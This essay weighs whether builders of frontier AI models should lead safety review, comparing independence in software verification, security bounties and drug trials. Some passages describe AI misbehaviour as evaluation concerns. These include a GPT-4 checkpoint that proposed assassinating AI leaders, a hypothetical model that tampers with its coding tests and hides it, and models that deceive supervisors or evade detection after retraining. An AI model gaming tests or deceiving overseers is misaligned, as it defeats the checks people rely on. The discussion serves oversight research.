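# Capability researchers as leaders of AI safety: expertise and conflict of interest

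## The question, the two arguments and the terms

A dual-role researcher builds frontier AI models and also judges or leads work on their safety, at the same time or in turn. Most dual-role researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Building these models is part of capability research, which is meant to make AI models able to do more. Safety research is meant to keep models from causing harm. It includes alignment (making a model pursue what its developers and users intend), evaluation, and safeguards such as filters that stop a model from helping with a crime.

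Many people who lead safety work came to it from capability research, and people in the field disagree about whether this is a strength or a conflict of interest. Defenders argue that only people who have trained AI systems understand them well enough to find their flaws. Critics argue that builders judge their own work too kindly. Both claims can be true, and if they are, a lab has to decide who reviews a model, what the reviewers can see, whom they report to and who can overrule them.

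### Three versions of the role

The mildest version is the former builder, who made a name in capability research and has since moved to safety full time. They may still own shares in the company and think about models as they did when training them, but their job no longer depends on making the next model more capable.

Other researchers do both jobs at once. A scientist who plans the training of a new model and also signs off on its risk assessment is reviewing their own decisions, and any delay they impose holds up their own work.

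A conflict of interest can also arise when safety staff who have never worked on capabilities report to the executive who runs capability research. OpenAI moved towards this arrangement in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reports that chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, under the new title of VP of Research and Safety. Glaese was also head of alignment, as Gizmodo noted, so she is not a pure case of a capability researcher in charge of safety. But she is now responsible for both research and the teams that may need to delay it.

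### How labs train and test a model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, a model learns to predict text and other data. This gives it broad knowledge but no consistent way of behaving. Post-training then shapes its behaviour. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

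The result of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) depends on what the developers reward. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) recount in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with one round of RLHF to make it helpful and a later round to make it harmless. A tester who used the model between the two rounds found that it tried to satisfy any request. When the tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating AI leaders and named them. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version, but people inside the company could learn things from it that customers using the finished product could not.

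Evaluation means testing what a model can do and what it tends to do, for instance whether it could carry out a cyberattack or whether it deceives its users. Developers can evaluate both the finished model and checkpoints, which are copies they save during training. Outsiders seldom test checkpoints. Most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for deeper outside checks.

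### The argument for insiders

The case for letting builders lead safety work rests on four premises, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

Much of what people know about training a frontier model is unwritten. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, made this point in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He said his safety colleagues are much better placed than any outsider to get a safety technique into Gemini, Google's main model, because they can work directly with the models and know which evaluations the Gemini team cares about, some of which are not public. Two of his examples involve obstacles that an outsider could miss even after a year of work. One is a monitor that cuts off users who attempt cybercrime. It is of little use if it also fires on ordinary traffic, which Nanda said papers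 often fail to check. In the other example, which is hypothetical, engineers find Gemini's internal concept of being ethical and turn it up. This would take very little extra computation, but it would be hard to engineer because it means changing highly optimised code that many other teams depend on.

A further premise is that some faults show only during training. Suppose a model learns halfway through a run to pass its coding tests by tampering with them, and later training teaches it to hide the habit without dropping it. Someone who reads samples from the middle of the run can catch this, but a tester who receives only the finished model may not. A safety department inside the same company may be no better off. A commenter on Remmelt Ellen's forum essay *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* pointed out that safety staff may not be privy to all of a lab's capability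 work, so capability staff may have more chances to raise the alarm. But this premise is about access, and a reviewer who had never built a model would have much of the same advantage if they could read the same samples and test the same checkpoints. It is an empirical question how much further advantage a builder would have from seeing many runs and knowing what a normal one looks like.

People who build AI may also be more willing to listen to other builders. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities, and published the 11 replies it received. One respondent wrote that "criticism is far more powerful coming from a high performer". Another thought that much of the benefit of safety researchers comes from their influence on norms and organisations, more than from their research. A commenter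 on Ellen's essay wrote that colleagues can dismiss a safety specialist who talks about catastrophe more easily than they can dismiss a worried engineer.

Nanda's account of influence is similar, but it concerns safety researchers. He thinks they gain the most by becoming trusted technical advisers with no ideology to push, and that DeepMind's safety team should call out scaremongering so that people listen when it finds something actually concerning. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised a more sceptical view, which he attributed to Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluation organisation METR. On this view, steering a large company takes consensus-building, which is a specialised skill, and machine learning researchers spend most of their time on research. Nanda saw some truth in that. He said that at DeepMind a few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and most safety researchers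 support them with evidence and working code. His main example of an influential adviser is his manager, Rohin Shah, one of DeepMind's safety leaders. So builders listen to people with technical standing, but that standing need not come from a job in capability research.

The last premise is that some safety methods are also capability methods. Guest and colleagues write that alignment techniques often both reduce large-scale risk and make a system more useful. The standard example is RLHF, which Paul Christiano and others developed as alignment research and companies then used to make chatbots people wanted. Several of the anonymous experts agreed that the distinction between safety and capability work is blurred, and one called it so fuzzy "as to often not be useful". Nanda went further when Wiblin asked him to defend the claim that safety work which does not advance capabilities a bit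 is probably bad safety work. He replied that the goal of safety is a model that does what people want, which is bound to be commercially useful, and that work should be judged by whether it advances safety more than it advances general capability.

He made an exception for evaluations, which he said have a different route to impact. This exception is important to the question of leadership. If safety and capability methods overlap, people who can build models will be good at inventing safety methods, but it does not follow that they should decide whether those methods worked. All four premises are stronger reasons to have builders do safety research, or advise on it, than to let them make the final judgment.

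The reply concerns speed and attention. Chen said the purpose of OpenAI's July reorganisation was to give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A month later, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) discussed a Financial Times report, which OpenAI disputes, that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team. The article set out a related defence, that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, written by people who do not work closely with the models. Analysts who sit beside the engineers can get a problem fixed the same week, but they also have more reason to keep on good terms with the engineers.

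### The argument against insiders

Money is the most obvious of the critics' concerns. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that a person can come to rely on a particular salary, and that equity can make them less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave the job or see the shares lose value. He also pointed out that anyone with investments tied to AI, which would include many outsiders, has a weaker form of the same problem.

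A career ties people to a company even when they own no shares in it. Ellen's essay stresses that managers can tell safety researchers to do work they never signed up for, and fire them if they refuse. The anonymous experts worried about less direct pressures. One warned that people in comfortable capability roles can keep getting promoted and, through inertia, never quite get round to the core safety problems. Another advised readers to keep asking themselves whether they were still able, financially and psychologically, to switch jobs.

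Social pressure affects even people who aren't thinking about money or rank. The expert who wrote about inertia also noticed that people at capability labs tend to hold, or to develop, the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that motivated reasoning and conformity explain much of this. Another respondent imagined someone who joins a lab to learn, befriends AI researchers, comes to admire the systems, and ends up agreeing that the risk is overblown, without having heard any argument that would have convinced them at the start. These are impressions, and selection could produce the same pattern, since people who already think alignment is easy have fewer qualms about joining. Carlsmith writes that people are "quite epistemically permeable", but he did not want to promise in advance that nothing he learned at Anthropic would bring him closer to his colleagues' views. It is hard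 to tell from outside whether someone's opinion has changed because of evidence or social pressure. Even Nanda, who argues for working inside labs, told Wiblin that he finds it a bit hard to keep a very different perspective from the people around him.

Allegiance is a researcher's attachment to a method they invented or favour, whether or not money is involved. Researchers who study clinical trials have long treated it as a possible source of bias. Nanda's practical advice shows how easily it could arise in AI. He recommends getting a safety technique into a product by building a coalition of people who care about it and will push for it. This is a sensible way to get a technique adopted, but it also means that the person who knows most about the technique has spent months advocating for it by the time anyone needs an impartial judgement on whether it works.

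A shared blind spot is a fault that several reviewers miss because they hold the same assumption. Unlike with everything above, honesty does not help. If everyone who trained a model believes that a certain test would reveal deception, and it does not, then even a builder with no shares in the company and no ambition will pass the model in good faith. Guest and colleagues warn of a related danger, that some alignment work can create a false sense of security, leading people to believe that a system's risks are low and to skip other precautions. Their remedies include external auditors.

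Money, career and social pressure affect every employee of a lab, including a safety specialist who has never trained a model. Carlsmith himself came from philosophy, not model-building, and was joining Anthropic to work on the character of its model, Claude. Allegiance and shared blind spots affect builders much more, because both come from having made the system under review. An objection to builders in particular, rather than to lab employees in general, therefore has to rest mainly on those two factors.

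Ellen draws a far stronger conclusion, that technical safety research at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does harm on balance. Besides describing the pressures on individuals, Ellen argues that safety methods help companies turn models into products, and that a visible safety effort helps them recruit idealistic staff and lobby politicians. In the comments, a member of 80,000 Hours disagreed, saying that a lab job can be the best step for some of its readers. One forum user argued that if safety-minded people stay away, less careful people will fill the posts. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) wrote that events since the first version of 80,000 Hours' advice in June 2023 had made the organisation more concerned about such work, though it still thought the work right for some people. This exchange is about where individuals should take jobs, so a person can disagree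 with Ellen and still not want builders to certify their own models.

Outsiders also face pressure from the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that draws on non-public information. An evaluator who needs the lab's permission to examine its next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one.

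### Three kinds of independence

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, and their terms for it are more exact than those in the AI debate. IEEE 1012 is a standard for verification and validation, the checks that show whether software meets its specification and serves its purpose. The 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) divides a reviewer's independence into three parts. A 2024 edition (IEEE, 2025) has replaced it, but the older division is still useful.

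Technical independence means the reviewers had no part in developing the software, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools. If they must share a tool with the developers, they first test it in case it hides the errors they are looking for. Managerial independence means the reviewers belong to an organisation separate from the developers and the programme's managers. They choose what to examine, how and when, and can report findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means someone other than the developers controls the reviewers' budget, so the developers cannot stop a review by moving its money elsewhere.

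An office can have one of these kinds of independence without another. In a chapter on the Space Shuttle's software, the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that reported directly to the centre's director rather than to the Shuttle programme. The office was managerially independent but not financially independent, because the Shuttle programme partly funded its reviews.

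IEEE also graded five common arrangements. Only the "classical" form, in which a separate organisation does the review, has all three kinds of independence in full, and regulations generally require it where an error could kill people. In an "internal" review, a company checks its own software, preferably with staff who did not write it, and each kind of independence is only conditional. IEEE's reasons closely match the case against insiders: reviewers may share the assumptions that hid an error from the developers, peer pressure may make their tests less rigorous, and the development group may divert their funds. The benefit it names, that staff already know the system, is the main argument for insiders.

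"Embedded" has a different meaning in AI than in IEEE's usage. In IEEE's "embedded" form, the reviewers come from the development organisation itself and have minimal independence. In AI, an embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside a lab with some of the access its staff have. This is closer to IEEE's "integrated" form, in which reviewers have their own management and budget but lose some technical independence by working side by side with the developers.

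Applied to the three versions of the dual role, the division gives the following result.

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A former builder leads safety full time | Missing for models they helped build; weakened for later models that use the same methods | Depends on the reporting line | Depends on who controls the safety budget |
| One person builds and judges at once | Missing | Missing | Missing wherever that person's side of the company controls both budgets |
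| A safety team reports to the head of capability research | Possible, if the team has its own staff and tests | Missing | Missing if that head controls the budget |

Even the best entries for a former capability researcher who now leads safety are conditional, because the same company still employs both the safety and capability sides. Having a safety team report to a capability chief is better than it looks in one respect, because the team can still have the fresh perspective that someone doing both jobs lacks. However, the team may find it harder to get anyone to act on what it finds.

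The table does not include personal shareholdings. Financial independence in IEEE's sense concerns the budget for the review, and a reviewer with a protected budget may still own a large amount of company stock. Recusal, which means withdrawing from a decision because of a conflict of interest, addresses that problem more directly, but it does little about blind spots if the replacement learned the work on the same team.

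Independence can also slow feedback to developers. The US Air Force told the committee behind the National Academies chapter that independent reviewers had found errors that would otherwise have been missed, and that the mere presence of a capable review team made developers more careful. But it had also found that the further a review team was from daily development, the longer its findings took to reach the developers.

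### An invented example

The trade between knowledge and candour can be put in numbers. The figures that follow are invented and describe no real lab. An insider notices 80% of the hazards in a model and reports 60% of those. An outsider notices only 50% but reports 95% of those. The share that surfaces is the product of the two rates:

- Insider: 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, or 48%.
- Outsider: 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475, or 47.5%.

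The insider brings only slightly more hazards to light than the outsider. A small drop in the share of noticed hazards that the insider reports, to below about 59.4%, would put the outsider ahead. Showing only that insiders know more, or only that outsiders speak more freely, is therefore not enough to determine which of them makes the better reviewer.

Using both the insider and the outsider surfaces many more hazards than using either alone. The insider either misses or doesn't report 52% of hazards, and the outsider fails to surface 52.5%. If these failures are independent, both fail on 0.52 × 0.525 = 0.273 of the hazards, so about 73% surface.

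Suppose that a fifth of all hazards lie in a blind spot the two reviewers share, while each one's overall rate stays the same. All the hazards they surface must then come from the other four-fifths, of which the insider surfaces 0.48 ÷ 0.8 = 60% and the outsider 0.475 ÷ 0.8, or about 59.4%. If their failures are independent within that group, together they surface 1 − (0.40 × 0.406), or about 84% of it, which is about 67% of all hazards. That is about six percentage points lower than it would be without the shared blind spot, and the difference could not be detected from either reviewer's separate record.

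The two weaknesses need different remedies. Raising the insider's reporting rate from 60% to 90%, through better protection or fewer shares, would bring the insider alone to 72%, nearly the figure reached by adding the outsider when the two share no blind spot. If they do share one, more candour cannot take the pair past 80%, and going higher requires someone who examines the model with different assumptions.

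The example counts all hazards equally, so a rude answer matters as much as help with a bioweapon. It leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who flagged everything would get a perfect score, even though people would soon ignore their reports. Its rates are fixed, but an insider may report more when an outsider is examining the same model, and the outsider's 50% depends on what the lab lets them see. It ignores time, so a hazard found after release counts the same as one found during training. It also leaves out the decision about whether to delay the model. That decision may depend on someone who saw the hazard and believed the report but still wanted to launch.

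## Software security: authors, reviewers and outside testers

Programmers asked who should check a developer's work long before AI companies did, and they kept good records. In a large open-source project, anyone can look up who wrote a change, who approved it and, if it contained a security flaw, often who found the flaw and when. Researchers have used these records to test whether experience makes someone a better reviewer and whether outsiders find flaws that insiders miss.

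### Myers's rule

In *The Art of Software Testing*, first published in 1979, Glenford Myers argued that "a programmer should avoid attempting to test his or her own program". *Myers' testing principles* (2015), a set of lecture slides from the University of Auckland, lists his reasons. One is that programmers are like writers, who are poor proofreaders of their own work. Another is that most programmers, after working to make a program run, cannot bring themselves to try to break it. The last is that when the author and the reviewer are the same person, they share the same blind spots. A programmer who has misread the specification will write the wrong program, then write tests that expect the wrong answer, and the program will pass.

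None of these reasons depends on dishonesty. In the book's section *The Psychology of Testing*, Myers defines testing as running a program "with the intent of finding errors". He argues that the intent matters because people steer towards their goals without noticing. Someone who sets out to show that a program works will tend to pick inputs that it handles well. One of his remedies, in the section *Software Testing Principles*, is to write down the exact expected output before running a test, because otherwise the tester is likely to accept a plausible wrong answer.

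Myers extended the rule to whole organisations, this time citing outside pressure. Testing can make a project late or push it over budget, so a team responsible for the schedule and costs has a reason to test less rigorously. He conceded that organisations find some of their own errors, and argued only that an objective, independent party can do the job more economically. He still left debugging to the original programmer, who can track down the cause of a known error more efficiently than anyone else.

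The Auckland slides suggest that the rule for organisations may suit only programs with a clear specification, because an independent tester may not know what the people who ordered the program want. This matters for AI because nobody can write down the correct output for everything a user might ask a chatbot.

### Heartbleed

Myers's reasoning suggests that a second person will often catch what the author missed. But both the programmer who wrote the code and the reviewer who checked it missed Heartbleed, one of the most serious security flaws ever found on the internet.

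OpenSSL is a free software library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In 2011 Robin Seggelmann, a German programmer, wrote a new feature for it called the heartbeat, which keeps an idle connection open. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. Seggelmann's code did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send five characters, state that there were 60,000, and receive the five characters followed by nearly 60,000 more from whatever was next in the server's memory. That could include passwords and the secret keys that protect the site. The fix was to compare the stated length with the real one and ignore any message shorter than stated.

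Seggelmann submitted the code at 11:59pm on New Year's Eve 2011, according to Linux Today's *Heartbleed coder admits oversight but backs open source*, though he said the timing had nothing to do with the mistake. Stephen Henson, an OpenSSL core developer, reviewed the code and added it to the project. The Register (2014) quotes Seggelmann as saying that Henson also "did not notice the missing check". OpenSSL released the faulty version in March 2012, and the flaw became public in April 2014. Neel Mehta of Google's security team and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, had found it independently of each other.

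Seggelmann also co-wrote the public specification for the heartbeat, which requires the receiving computer to discard a message whose stated length is too large. He therefore knew the feature about as well as anyone could, but he still left that check out of his code. Henson, who reviewed the code, also missed the omission. He had not written the code, so he had some technical independence, though he worked on the same project. Linux Today describes OpenSSL as written and reviewed by volunteers, which makes it hard to blame a launch date or a manager.

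Seggelmann told *The Guardian* that the eventual discovery showed the value of open code. *The Register* was more critical, saying that perhaps only two people had studied the change, in a library of 429,699 lines, before other companies adopted it. Both readings fit the facts. Strangers could have read the faulty code at any time in those two years, but the flaw was not found until someone with the skill and a reason to look did so. Heartbleed does not show how often review fails, because it is famous for a failure of review, and the flaws that Henson caught did not make the news.

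### Whether experience makes a better reviewer

In a more controlled test, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. None of them had built the application, so the study tested general experience and doesn't show how well an author would have done. With 30 people and one application, it is also too small to rule out that experience helps a little.

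Experience seems to help people avoid writing security flaws. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (Bosu et al., 2014) examined 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 changes that contained a security flaw. Experienced contributors had written most of the 413, but a change by a less experienced contributor was between 1.8 and 24 times as likely to be flawed. Both can be true because experienced contributors write most of the code. For example, if they write 900 changes and 1% are flawed, while less experienced contributors write 100 and 5% are flawed, the experienced group produces nine flawed changes and the other group five. The study could overstate the gap, since it counted flaws found in code review, and reviewers may scrutinize less experienced contributors' work more closely.

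This supports part of the argument for insiders, because people who know a system well make fewer mistakes in it. Whether they are also better at seeing other people's mistakes is a separate question. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied this question in Chromium OS, the open-source version of the system that runs Google's Chromebook laptops. They searched 404,878 code reviews for comments containing security terms, read the likely ones by hand, and confirmed 516 reviews in which somebody had caught a flaw. They then took 239 flaws that developers had fixed later, traced each to the changes that introduced it, and found 374 reviews that had let a flawed change through. The two groups came from separate searches, so these numbers do not give the share of flaws that reviewers catch.

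The researchers then fitted a statistical model to 18 features of each review. Given one successful and one failed review at random, the model would rank them correctly about 91% of the time. To the researchers' surprise, developers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a flaw. Veterans may have less time for each review or get the hardest changes, so this need not mean that reviewing makes people worse at it. A second result favours insiders more clearly. The more often the author and the reviewer had reviewed each other's work, the more likely the reviewer was to catch the flaw. On this evidence, familiarity did more to help reviewers catch flaws than to make them go easy on close colleagues.

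Paul and colleagues also found that Chromium OS's own reviewers tended to catch flaws that were visible in a few lines, such as a wrongly calculated buffer size. They more often missed flaws that show only when the code runs or that require an understanding of a larger part of the system. One of the harder categories was input validation, or checking data that comes from outside, which the heartbeat code failed to do. The reviewers often missed flaws that depend on the larger system, even though insiders ought to have their greatest advantage there. The study did not give the same code to outsiders, who might have done worse.

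Seniority may predict so little partly because most reviewers are looking for something other than security flaws. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, of whom 105 worked on security-sensitive software, and asked what they focus on when they review code. Only nine mentioned security. When the researchers then brought it up, 111 said that they always considered it. Some of the 111 probably gave the answer that sounded right, but the gap fits Myers's view that people find what they set out to find. A capability researcher who looks at training runs every day may likewise miss signs that a model has learned to cheat if they are only looking for signs that a run is failing.

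### What outsiders find

Votipka and colleagues (2018) interviewed 25 people who look for security flaws, both in-house testers and outside hackers. The two groups worked in broadly similar ways but got different results, largely because their experience differed. Testers knew their own company's program and could ask the people who wrote it, while hackers had seen more kinds of flaw across many programs. This qualifies the argument that insiders "know more", because an outsider who is less familiar with a particular system may still understand better how systems fail.

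Bug bounties, in which a company pays anyone who reports a genuine flaw, give the best evidence of how much this difference matters, which the interviews cannot show. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined the bounties for Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox browsers. Over three years Google paid about $580,000 for 501 reports, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190, or $3,000 each. Reports that earned a bounty accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

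SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* reports the paper's finding that Chrome's bounties cost $485 a day and Firefox's $658, compared with about $500 a day for one member of a browser security team. Finifter and colleagues concluded that bounties are good value, and for the company they probably are. But one insider found about 70% as many flaws in Chrome's stable version, the one ordinary people use, as all the paid outsiders combined. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in that version, while its most productive in-house researcher found 263. The cost figures also cover only the rewards that Google and Mozilla paid, and leave out the time staff spend reading every report, including the worthless ones.

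Bounties also complicate the argument about money, because a bounty hunter earns nothing without finding a problem, while a lab employee with shares may lose money by finding one. The hunter still depends on the company, which decides whether the report is valid and how much to pay. Some hunters later take their skill inside a company, where they face the same pressures as other employees. SecurityWeek reports that Google and Mozilla had each hired at least three successful bounty hunters.

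Outside testers may give a company a benefit it could not get by hiring more staff, because they tend to report different flaws from insiders. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) compared the two groups using 25,358 reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. Outsiders had made almost half of the Chromium reports and about 30% of the Firefox reports. In both browsers, the two groups differed significantly in the types of flaw they reported, how severe the flaws were and which parts of the program they affected. In Chromium, for instance, insiders most often reported memory buffer errors, in which a program reads or writes past the end of the space set aside for some data, while outsiders most often reported the use of a pointer to memory that the program had already released.

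Part of the difference comes from when each group looks for flaws. About 79% of outside reports for Chromium concerned stable releases, compared with 50% of inside reports. Outsiders could also examine development versions, but only 198 people reported flaws in those, compared with 1,297 for stable releases. Insiders therefore did more to catch flaws before the public was exposed to them. The researchers suggest paying bounty hunters to look earlier. To do the same, an AI lab would also have to give outsiders access to its unfinished models.

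Atefi and colleagues also found that about 9% of the flaws in stable releases of each browser were independently reported by a second person. The low rate suggests that one more person looking for flaws usually finds something new, though quick repairs also leave less time for a second discovery. The researchers identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. Outsiders seldom reported flaws in the Firefox component that attackers exploited most. These cases are too few to do more than hint that outsiders may tend to miss the same flaws.

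Outside testers were still useful to Google in 2025. In a January 2026 note in its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, Google thanked them for "actionable and sometimes surprising reports". Google also pays them, which is better evidence of their usefulness than polite thanks. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* says Google paid $17 million in bounties to more than 700 people in 2025, but it cites a source from 2024, so the year is uncertain.

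Outsiders now also use AI tools to find flaws. In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed 12 flaws, all of which the security start-up AISLE had found with an AI system. Two months later Anthropic and Mozilla announced that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Many people had examined both programs for years, and OpenSSL had received far more attention since Heartbleed. The tools could read all of the source code, an advantage that outsiders usually lack when they examine AI models.

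### Three ways to organise a review

Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle mandatory in 2004, two years after Bill Gates told staff to put security ahead of new features. In the version published in 2010, each product has a security "champion" from the product team, who knows the code, and a security adviser from outside the team, usually from a central security group. At the start of the project, the team and the adviser agree on a "bug bar", which sets how severe a flaw must be to stop a release. This follows the same logic as Myers's advice to write down the expected result in advance. People find it easier to set a strict limit before they know their own product will fail it.

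The team then lists ways someone might attack the design, runs automated checks on the code, and tests the program with deliberately malformed input. Before release, the adviser leads a Final Security Review, which compares the results of this work with the bug bar. The product may pass, or pass with exceptions that the team must fix later. If the adviser and the team cannot agree, the adviser withholds approval and the team may not release the product. The team must then fix the problems or take the dispute to senior executives, who can overrule the adviser. The adviser is therefore independent of the product team but not of Microsoft. Under IEEE 1012, this would be an internal review.

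NASA made its reviewers more independent of its builders. Its independent verification and validation programme, which opened in West Virginia in 1993, grew out of the inquiries that followed the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. The agency's central safety office oversees and funds the programme, so a mission cannot cut the reviewers' budget to save money. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center lacked this protection.

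NASA requires analysts from outside the mission team to review the software for its most important missions. The analysts concentrate on the functions that could do the most damage if they failed. They use their own methods to examine the requirements, design, code and tests while the mission team is still producing them, and they record each problem with a severity rating. The mission team must either fix each problem or explain why it accepts the risk. If the two sides still disagree, the analysts can take the matter to the safety office, and they present their view at the reviews before launch. They cannot stop the launch themselves, but the agency's managers must hear their objection before deciding.

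In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team of security researchers who look for flaws in widely used software, most of it made by other companies. The team is not part of any company's release process and normally examines software that is already public. It reports each flaw privately to the software's maker, who has 90 days to fix it. If the maker meets the deadline, Project Zero usually waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. If the maker misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes anyway. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days.

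The deadline applies to Google's own products too. In November 2022 the team publicly criticised several phone makers for failing to pass on fixes that the chip designer Arm had issued months earlier, and Google's Pixel phones were among those it named. Still, Google pays the researchers and could change the policy or close the team. The rule protects them because it is public and applies to everyone. If Google asked for special treatment, it would have much more trouble holding Microsoft or Apple to the deadline.

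Among these three, the reviewers most independent of the builders do not have the most power to stop them. Microsoft's adviser works for the same company as the product team but can hold up a release until an executive intervenes. NASA's analysts have their own methods, managers and budget, but can only advise. Project Zero can publish its findings even if a product manager objects, but it cannot delay anything. A lab that wants its reviewers to have both independence and authority has to provide for each separately.

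### Where the comparison with AI stops

Project Zero's deadline works because a security flaw can usually be demonstrated. Once Heartbleed was public, anyone could send a server a false message length and see what came back. The result did not depend on whether the tester had written encryption software or owned shares in a rival. Similarly, a bounty hunter does not need a reputation if the company's engineers can reproduce the failure from the report.

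Developers can confirm some faults in AI models directly. If a tester finds a prompt that makes a model give working instructions for a weapon, the developer can run the prompt. But a lab that is about to release a model also has to judge claims it can't confirm this way, such as that the model will not deceive its users when it has a chance to. If a test finds no deception, there may be none, or the test may be a poor one. Software has this problem too, and the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The problem is less serious for security teams, because much of their work is finding and repairing particular flaws.

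Even a positive finding may not settle an argument about AI. If an outside tester builds an artificial scenario in which a model lies to its supervisor, the developer can answer that nobody would ever use the model that way, and the tester can reply that the lie is evidence of a tendency that will appear elsewhere. Running the scenario again will not show who is right. Repairs are also harder to check than in ordinary software. Adding the missing comparison to the heartbeat code permanently fixed the vulnerability, but retraining a model may remove the lying or may only make it harder to detect.

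The record in software is therefore good evidence that outsiders find flaws that capable insiders miss. It is weaker evidence about whose judgement to trust when nobody can demonstrate a flaw. In those cases, the reviewer's motives and assumptions matter much more.

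## Clinical trials: sponsors, inventors and monitoring committees

Software testers can usually show a sceptic the flaw they have found, but medical researchers can rarely show that a drug works by pointing to a patient who recovered, because the patient might have recovered anyway. They rely on randomised trials, in which they assign patients by chance to the new treatment or to a comparison, such as an older drug or a dummy pill (placebo). They then count how many people in each group reach an endpoint, such as recovery or a heart attack. The company that makes the drug often pays for the trial, as its sponsor. The doctors who run it, called investigators, tend to be specialists who have worked on the drug or its rivals for years.

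A sponsor testing its own drug is in much the same position as an AI lab testing its own model. But there are far more drug trials than frontier models, so researchers can compare trials with and without a particular conflict of interest.

### Industry money and favourable results

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (2017), used 75 papers to compare company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Only four papers compared harms, and the combined estimate was very imprecise, so there was little basis for conclusions about them.

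Sloppy methods do not explain the gap. Sponsored and independent studies did about equally well at assigning patients by chance, following them up and reporting the outcomes they had planned to report. Sponsored studies were 1.25 times as likely to have satisfactory blinding, which means keeping patients, doctors or assessors from knowing who received which treatment. Companies can presumably afford well-run trials and have staff who know how to run them, and the argument for relying on insiders rests on the same kind of expertise. Yet the results still tended to favour the sponsor, and Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checklists for judging a trial's quality do not capture the reason.

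The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called it "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). The comparison doesn't support so strong a claim. Companies drop weak drugs early and spend their money on the ones most likely to succeed, so a sponsored trial may start with a better drug. A company can also pick an easy comparison without breaking any rule. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Even if such a trial is honest and perfectly blinded, doctors can't learn from it whether a rival's drug is better.

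One of the review's results is harder to explain by better drugs. Sponsored studies were less likely than independent ones to draw conclusions that agreed with their own results, with a ratio of 0.83. If 90 of every 100 independent studies had matching conclusions, only about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones would. A good drug should improve a study's results and conclusions together, so it doesn't explain a mismatch between them. The figure is based on six papers, and its uncertainty range extends almost to no difference, but it suggests that people described their findings more favourably than the results justified.

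Investigators' own finances show a similar pattern. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, cites a study of 190 trials by Ahn and colleagues (2017), in which trials whose authors declared conflicts of interest had more positive results than those whose authors declared none. The positive results might lead to the conflicts, since companies want doctors with a record of successful trials as consultants and speakers. But *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* found no link between declared conflicts and results that favoured the funder in 178 trials of hand surgery, though a sample of that size could easily miss a modest link.

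The main lesson for AI is that a lab could follow every accepted rule for running an evaluation and still make its model look safer than it is, because the lab chooses which dangers to test for and which older model to compare it with.

### Advisers who know the drug

Drug regulators have had to decide whether to take advice from experts who also work for the industry. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a difficult decision, it can convene a committee of outside specialists, who question the company and vote. The Searle Civil Justice Institute, which set up a task force on these committees, said the experience that qualifies someone to serve often comes with financial ties to drug companies, and that strict rules against those ties may leave the FDA with worse advice.

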